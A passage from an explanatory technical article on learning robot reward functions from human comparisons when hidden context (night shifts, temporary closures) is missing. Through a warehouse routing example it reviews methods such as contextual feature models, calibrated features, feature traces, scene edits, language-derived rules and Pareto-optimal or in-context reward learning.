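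*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. The learner keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, starts again on the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. A rule that maximises information gain then favours questions about the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the reward by an average of 13% over standard active learning after five questions, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case.

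In a study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the new starting belief and with and without an explanation. The new belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But here, too, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, where the robot had to make the diagnosis itself, it sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded what it had learned about it.

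Both methods require a list of candidate features. If the list contains travel time and crossings of A and B, the robot can detect that the operator treats B inconsistently and ask about it. The operator might usefully reply that it depends on the shift. But the robot can't name the shift or a closure itself, since neither is on the list. The spread that distributional preference learning estimates doesn't identify the missing circumstance either.

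The explanations can also hide missing context. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the learner assumes that a person who hears an explanation judges only by the features it names. If the robot tells the operator to focus on crossings of B, the operator may ignore a closure that would otherwise have decided the answer. The answers would then fit the model better than the operator's real judgement does.

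### The limit of what choices can show

A designer cannot tell missing context from carelessness using choices alone unless they assume something about errors. Suppose the learner knows exactly how often each route wins in the three-route example. For any weights, it can set the accuracy on each pair to the share of answers that agree with those weights, and the model will then reproduce the data perfectly.

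| Comparison | Share of answers | Accuracy needed if A = 1, B = 2.5 | Accuracy needed if A = 3, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over direct | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Direct over long | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Middle over long | 85% | 85% | 15% |

The two sets of weights fit equally well, although the first favours the middle route and the second favours the direct one. The second set looks absurd because it requires an operator who is usually wrong. Assuming that accuracy is above one half would exclude it, but missing context can make that assumption false.

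Repeated questions add information, but interpreting the answers requires assumptions. An operator who has a 20% chance of misreading the map at the start of a session, and doesn't notice until the end, would give the same answers as the operator with the night shift. And if the relevant circumstance changed from minute to minute, such as forklifts passing through B, the operator's answers would look like independent slips.

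The psychologists' debate is about a similar choice of assumptions. In Psychological Review, Birnbaum contrasts two explanations of why a person's choices vary. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober assume that the person draws a preference order at random from a mixture for each choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez assume that preferences are fixed within a block and that random errors cause the variation.

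*What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers that disagreement may reflect lasting differences in preference, but may also arise because people have to choose when neither option is better to them. The operator could be in this position when choosing between the middle and direct routes while A is closed. Buttons for "no preference" and "neither is acceptable" would let the operator say so, whereas repeating the forced choice would only show that the answers vary.

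The most useful evidence therefore comes from sources other than the choices, such as a maintenance schedule or the operator's own account. The robot can also ask the operator to make the same comparison on randomly chosen day and night shifts. If the operator reliably prefers the direct route at night, a model that includes the shift will predict the answers better, whatever the reason. The reason still matters for choosing the route, because if the night-time screen makes area B hard to see, the operator may be approving crossings by mistake.

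## Putting the context into the model

The operator wants the middle route on an ordinary day, the direct route at night and the long route during a closure. A robot that knew the circumstances of each trip could drive accordingly. If trips have the same mix of contexts as the questions did (65% ordinary days, 20% nights and 15% closures), its average cost would be

$$0.65 \times 7 + 0.20 \times 5.5 + 0.15 \times 8 = 6.85$$

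If a robot has to use one route for every trip, its best choice is the long route, which averages 8. A learner would pick the middle route from the operator's comparisons, and that route averages 8.35. A robot that knows only part of the context falls in between.

| What the robot knows | Ordinary day | Night | A closed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the comparisons | Middle | Middle | Middle | 8.35 |
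| The average cost of each route | Long | Long | Long | 8 |
| The shift | Long | Direct | Long | 7.5 |
| The closures | Middle | Middle | Long | 7.15 |
| Both | Middle | Direct | Long | 6.85 |

A robot that knows about closures saves 0.85 minutes per trip compared with the best single route, and one that knows the shift saves 0.5. A designer who can record only one of them should therefore record the closures, although they are rarer. These minutes include the cost function's penalties for crossings as well as travel time. In travel time alone, the fully informed robot averages 5.9 minutes and the middle route takes 6, so the robot's advantage comes almost entirely from lower penalties for where it drives.

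### A circumstance the robot can record

A clock and a shift plan tell the robot whether it is night. The designer might then add a feature that is 1 at night and 0 by day, but this would achieve nothing. Both routes in a comparison face the same shift, so the new term adds the same amount to both costs and cancels. The shift has to change the weight on something that differs between the routes, such as crossings of B:

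$$C(P, z) = \phi(P)\cdot w + \delta\, z\, \phi_B(P) + t(P)$$

Here $z$ is 1 at night and 0 otherwise, $\phi_B(P)$ is the number of times the route crosses B, and $\delta$ is the change in B's weight at night. For this operator, $\delta$ is −2, so B's weight falls from 2.5 to 0.5 at night. The cost is still a weighted sum, so the robot can find the best route for each shift with the same shortest-path methods.

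The operator's answers no longer conflict. "Middle over direct" by day means B is at least 2, and "direct over middle" at night means B + δ is at most 2. The weight on A is the same on both shifts, so the learner can estimate it from answers from either shift.

The designer could instead give every context its own complete set of weights, but the robot would have too few answers for each set. In the 2019 simulations of Wilde and colleagues, the specifications had 26 to 52 rules and the learner could ask 30 questions. Even the better method typically needed 17 questions before it gave the right region a probability above one half. With 52 rules and three contexts, the learner would have to estimate 156 weights, and about 20 of its questions would fall on ordinary days, six at night and four or five during closures. Separate weights for each weekday and shift would leave about two questions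 per set.

If only B's weight depends on the shift, 52 rules need 53 weights. A designer who suspects that more weights change at night can give each of them its own $\delta$ and start with the belief that most $\delta$s are close to zero. The estimates then move only slightly after a few night-time answers, and further if the answers show a consistent pattern.

An experiment by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues shows a similar effect of splitting the data. One of their baselines learns several reward functions on top of a shared representation. When 100 questions were divided among 25 or 50 reward functions, each function received only four or two questions. These versions usually did worse than versions with one or 10 reward functions. The researchers suggest that two to four questions per function may be too few to learn a useful representation.

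Sharing causes errors if the designer shares a weight that changes between contexts. For example, if poor lighting makes the operator more cautious about A at night, the learner will mix the daytime and nighttime weights for A into one estimate. The operator can help prevent this by marking a rule as "daytime only" when drawing it, which takes less effort than answering several comparisons.

A model with shared weights can also do well on average and badly in a rare context. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) studies predictions that must rely on different features in different contexts, such as a self-driving car's with and without a pedestrian crossing, so it measures error in the worst context instead of average error. By this standard, always taking the middle route is a poor policy, because during a closure it has twice the cost of the long route.

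### A prohibition with an expiry time

A closure needs a hard rule, like a safety rule but temporary, rather than a weight. The operator or a maintenance system enters area A and an end time, and until then the route planner treats every stretch inside A as missing from the map. The ordinary weight of 1 stays in the model and applies again when the rule expires.

While the rule is in force, the robot should not ask about routes through A. If it learns of the closure only afterwards, it can remove the answers it collected in the meantime that involve a route through A, including comparisons of two routes that both cross A, since those answers may have been arbitrary. It can keep answers that compare two routes avoiding A.

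A doubting learner removes an answer by leaving its likelihood out of the product. In the earlier example with five answers, the operator gave the first one, "long over middle", while A was closed. Removing that answer raises the belief in the middle route from 76% to 91%. A trusting learner would have to rebuild its feasible set from the remaining inequalities, which would bring the true weights back into the set. Either learner should also restore the route that was its current best before the closure.

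The designer should choose which answers to delete by when the operator gave them, regardless of what the answers were. Deleting only the answers that contradict the current estimate would make any estimate look better supported, including a wrong one.

An expiry time can be wrong too. Driving through A during a closure is 8 minutes worse than taking the long route, whereas an unnecessary detour is only 1 minute worse than the middle route. If $q$ is the probability that A is closed, the middle route has an expected cost of $7 + 9q$, which exceeds the long route's 8 once $q$ is above one in nine. The robot should therefore stay out of A even when a closure is fairly unlikely, and a rule that expires an hour late does much less harm than one that expires an hour early. If the closure protects people, the operator should confirm that the crew has left before the robot enters. Someone also has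 to remember to enter the rule, so an answer may still reflect a closure that isn't in the system.

### Learning how much the context matters

Sometimes the robot has recorded the circumstance, but nobody can say how much it should change the weights. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues address this with calibrated features. A calibrated feature takes the value of an ordinary feature and everything else the robot has measured, and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The weights then apply to the adjusted values.

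In the warehouse, a crossing of B could have a calibrated value of 1 by day and 0.2 at night. With the same weight of 2.5 in both cases, the crossing would add a penalty of 2.5 minutes by day and 0.5 minutes at night.

To learn the adjustment, the robot asks the user to make comparisons called contextual feature queries. It shows two situations and asks in which one the robot respects a particular feature better. The user might pick an empty mug near a laptop over a full one, or answer that two distances from a stove are equally good because the stove is off in both. "Equal" answers show where a feature doesn't matter. A neural network learns the adjustment from these answers, and ordinary comparisons then determine the weights.

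The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the stove's heat and a property of the object, such as how full the cup was. When context affected one feature, they trained the calibrated feature on 100 contextual queries. After 5 to 10 further ordinary comparisons, the learned rewards were up to 15% more accurate than those of the baselines, which had used the same 100 queries for general comparisons. The method also needed a tenth as many comparisons to match the baselines' accuracy. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features and each method had 300 training queries. The tests probably favour the method, because the simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form it assumes.

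In the in-person study, the 12 participants answered 100 queries about each of two features, distance from a person and distance from a stove. They then rated the unadjusted feature and models trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all three trained models above the unadjusted feature. Ratings improved significantly from 25 to 50 queries and then levelled off. For distance from a person, six participants taught roughly the same pattern and the other six taught five different ones. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each taught something else.

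Even 25 queries about a single feature would use up a typical warehouse budget. An operator could start from a widely shared pattern and correct it, but the pattern would have needed correcting for about half of the participants in this small study.

The method can also miss situations in which a feature is irrelevant. In the simulations with continuous contexts, the randomly chosen queries didn't cover such situations well enough, and the robot failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. The designer still has to supply understandable base features, and the robot has to measure the context. The method can't replace a hard rule during a closure, because it adjusts how much a feature counts instead of setting limits.

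### Teaching a missing feature

The cost function may also lack a feature, such as the distance to the break area in an earlier example. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the person teach the missing feature directly. When someone corrects the robot and no weights explain the correction well, the robot asks for feature traces. In a trace, the person moves the robot from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards, ideally in several directions and from different heights.

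Each trace contains many small comparisons, because the feature should be stronger at every earlier point than at every later one. A trace with 39 points, about the average in the experiments, yields 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces yield 7,410, plus 90 pairs that mark the starting points as roughly equal to each other and the end points as roughly equal to each other. The robot fits a small neural network to these pairs, using the logistic model to allow for occasional mistakes by the person. It adds the learned feature to its existing ones with a weight of 0, then learns the actual weight from the correction it couldn't explain before.

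The researchers compared this with a method that learns a reward from demonstrations using a neural network. On three tasks with a real robot arm, using data from an expert, feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data they tested. In a second experiment, 12 people gave 10 traces for each of three features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than the expert's, but much closer to the expert's than to untrained features. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

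The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. People who only sense that something is wrong may find teaching a feature harder. According to the paper, an abstract feature such as comfort may be hard to express in traces, and a discontinuous one such as a constraint may be cumbersome. A closure is discontinuous, and an operator can't drag a robot from day into night, so traces suit the break area better than the other two examples.

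Adding the feature may not be enough to find its weight. If only the routes through B pass the break area, as in the earlier example, the robot still needs a comparison between routes that differ in only one of these two respects. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that the person teaches each feature before demonstrating the whole task. This also works only for features that someone thinks of in advance. In simulations in Wilde's thesis, a robot adapts to repeated corrections without being given the features of the environment that the user considers.

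Another drawback of moving the robot is that it can leave the reason for the correction unclear. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table, and any of these could have been the reason. To avoid this ambiguity, the system in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person edit the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason the original motion was unacceptable.

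In one test, an irrelevant cup sat next to the laptop. When the robot moved in the traces, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, a model that described each object relative to the robot's gripper came close to the correct feature. Two other new models marked too wide an area as costly, and the earlier method of Bobu and colleagues couldn't link the feature to the laptop.

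In another test, which resembles the night shift, the robot should avoid the laptop only when the cup it is carrying is open. The researchers gave ordinary traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed one. Two models that represent the scene as a network of related objects learned with almost no error that the closed cup made the laptop irrelevant. The earlier method learned the same feature for both cups because its input didn't include whether a cup was open.

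An operator could use the same technique on a warehouse map. The robot would keep its proposed route, and the operator would move the break area or mark B as empty until the route became acceptable. The map would need a way to show both, much as the models needed a label for "open". The evidence is preliminary, because the researchers produced all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people choose between moving the robot and editing the scene.

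### Rules in everyday language

An operator can often explain a circumstance in one sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) observes that robots mostly use language to learn how to do a task rather than which features matter, and that earlier methods for changing a robot's features each support only one kind of edit, whether adding a feature, removing one or widening its scope. A warehouse may need more than one kind of edit. After teaching the robot about the break area, for example, the operator might want to remove a rule that only served as a substitute for it.

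In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns such sentences into stored rules. A model that interprets images describes the scene from the robot's camera, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present. A language model combines this description with what the user wrote and adds, changes or deletes a rule. Each rule records the preference, the context in which it applies and an explanation, so the user can read and edit it. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed requirements, and the language model is instructed not to store a rule that conflicts with them.

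As the robot drives, another language model selects the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, which set the importance of efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed. A navigation program then controls the robot's movement. The researchers trained this program beforehand for many combinations of weights, so the weights can change with the context without retraining.

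The researchers tested each part. On 70 indoor images, the chosen image model identified the type of room 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. For 27 scenes, they compared the four numbers with values they had set by hand. The mean error was 0.10 with the best language model and 0.44 with the worst. In a user study, 24 people wrote preferences for five images and rated the resulting rules on a seven-point scale. The rules from the two language models averaged 6.35 and 6.08 for how easy they were to interpret. The participants didn't see a robot act on the rules, so they could judge only whether the rules looked right.

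The researchers also ran a real robot five times under each condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. When they asked it to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. Other preferences had side effects. For example, prioritising efficiency shortened the robot's path through the kitchen from 3.26 to 2.96 metres but lowered its average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so by these averages the trip took over twice as long.

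Describing a scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and computing new weights took another 3.3. The navigation program keeps running with the old weights, so the robot doesn't have to stop. At its normal speed in the office, it would cover about 3 metres in that time, slightly more than the whole test route. This delay is acceptable for a change of shift but too long when a person steps into the aisle, so collision avoidance has to work without waiting for new weights.

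Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the image model may detect people who aren't there or miss people who are, which would change the weights unexpectedly. A camera also can't see a maintenance schedule. The system may also delete an old rule when a new preference contradicts it. If the operator writes "avoid A" during an afternoon closure without saying it is temporary, the system could replace a permanent rule. The researchers suggest asking the user about such conflicts instead of leaving the decision to the language model. In a warehouse, the robot could ask how long a new rule should apply.

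### Circumstances that nobody records

If neither the robot nor the operator supplies the context, the learner can still look for groups of answers that belong together. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn a set of reward functions or behaviours instead of one, so that each hidden group has a suitable one. The algorithm begins with many random candidates. To select one, it shuffles the answers and goes through them in order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each answer. If none of the remaining candidates agrees with an answer, they all stay. After repeating this with many shuffles, the algorithm makes small random changes to the selected candidates and starts again.

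Suppose the candidates include the operator's weights for ordinary days, nights and closures. If a shuffle begins with "direct over middle", only the night weights remain. If it begins with "middle over direct", the ordinary and closure weights remain, and "long over middle" then leaves only the closure weights. Different shuffles thus lead to the weights for different contexts, without any labels.

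Each candidate is a complete set of weights, so it always compares routes under the same circumstances, unlike distributional preference learning. The researchers also repeated that method's jailbreak test. Without risk aversion, their reward models scored the harmful reply higher in 17.6% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model and over 30% for the distributional ones. With risk aversion, the rate was 15.0%, slightly worse than the best distributional result of 13.4%. In a simulated maze, their method found one behaviour for people who preferred the upper door and another for people who preferred the lower door, whereas a comparison method found only one of the two.

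The researchers prove that the best behaviour for every hidden group is among the Pareto-optimal candidates, those that no other candidate makes redundant. The proof assumes answers without errors, and it doesn't show that every Pareto-optimal candidate belongs to a real group. For example, weights of 3 and 0.5 also agree with "direct over middle" and "long over middle", although the operator gave one answer at night and the other during a closure. A shuffle that begins with these two answers would select weights that the operator never has. A misclick could keep a false candidate in the set in the same way.

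The robot also has to find out which candidate applies now, which takes a few answers from the same context. Suppose it knows the three sets of weights and their shares, and the operator misclicks 5% of the time. If a shift begins with "direct over middle", the probability that it is night rises from 20% to 83%, so a robot that treated this one answer as conclusive would be wrong 17% of the time. A second identical answer raises the probability to 99%.

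Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, instead of a fixed set of candidates. They train it on the choices of many people. Given a few answers from a new person as input, it predicts that person's next choice without further training.

The researchers prove that a simplified transformer that sees only choices will mispredict some people, however many answers it receives. It averages the answers and converts the average into preferences with one fixed linear rule. If someone already chooses the same way almost every time, doubling the strength of their preferences hardly changes the average, so no linear rule can be right for everyone. They call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but their theorem covers only this simplified network. A logistic model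 fitted separately to each person could recover that person's weights from enough varied comparisons, provided the person's errors follow that model.

One solution is to record how long each answer takes. In a standard model of decisions, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options, and this happens sooner when the difference between the options is large. If choosing one option counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, dividing the average answer by twice the average response time gives the difference in reward.

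The researchers tested this on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods, and treated some participants as new. For these people, the network predicted the following shares of choices correctly:

| Answers from the new person | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so four answers provide little information here. In simulations, response times raised the simplified network's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for unfamiliar people, but lowered it from 93.6% to 87.8% for people similar to those in the training data. Response times may also be unreliable in a warehouse, where an operator might take a phone call between seeing a question and answering it. The network would treat that delay as a sign of a weak preference.

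Both approaches need more data than one operator is likely to provide. They would be more practical for a company with many warehouses, which could learn the common patterns from all its operators and use a new operator's answers to choose among them. An unusual closure would still look like noise until it had occurred often enough to form a pattern.

### Setting the accuracy again

Once the model includes the shift, the learner should raise its estimate of the operator's accuracy. If the operator misclicks on 5% of questions, the accuracy on middle against direct is 77% when the model omits the shift and 95% when it includes it. A learner that knows this accuracy and repeats the comparison on separate occasions needs an average of 7.3 answers to reach 99% confidence at 77% accuracy, but 2.2 daytime answers at 95%.

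The system should not raise its estimate of the answers' accuracy to 100%, because a single misclick could then permanently rule out the right route. The designer can compare the estimate with the rate of misclicks, measured by repeating questions within a session. If 5% of answers are misclicks but 12% still contradict the improved model, the remaining 7% suggests that the model is missing another circumstance or that one of the records is wrong.
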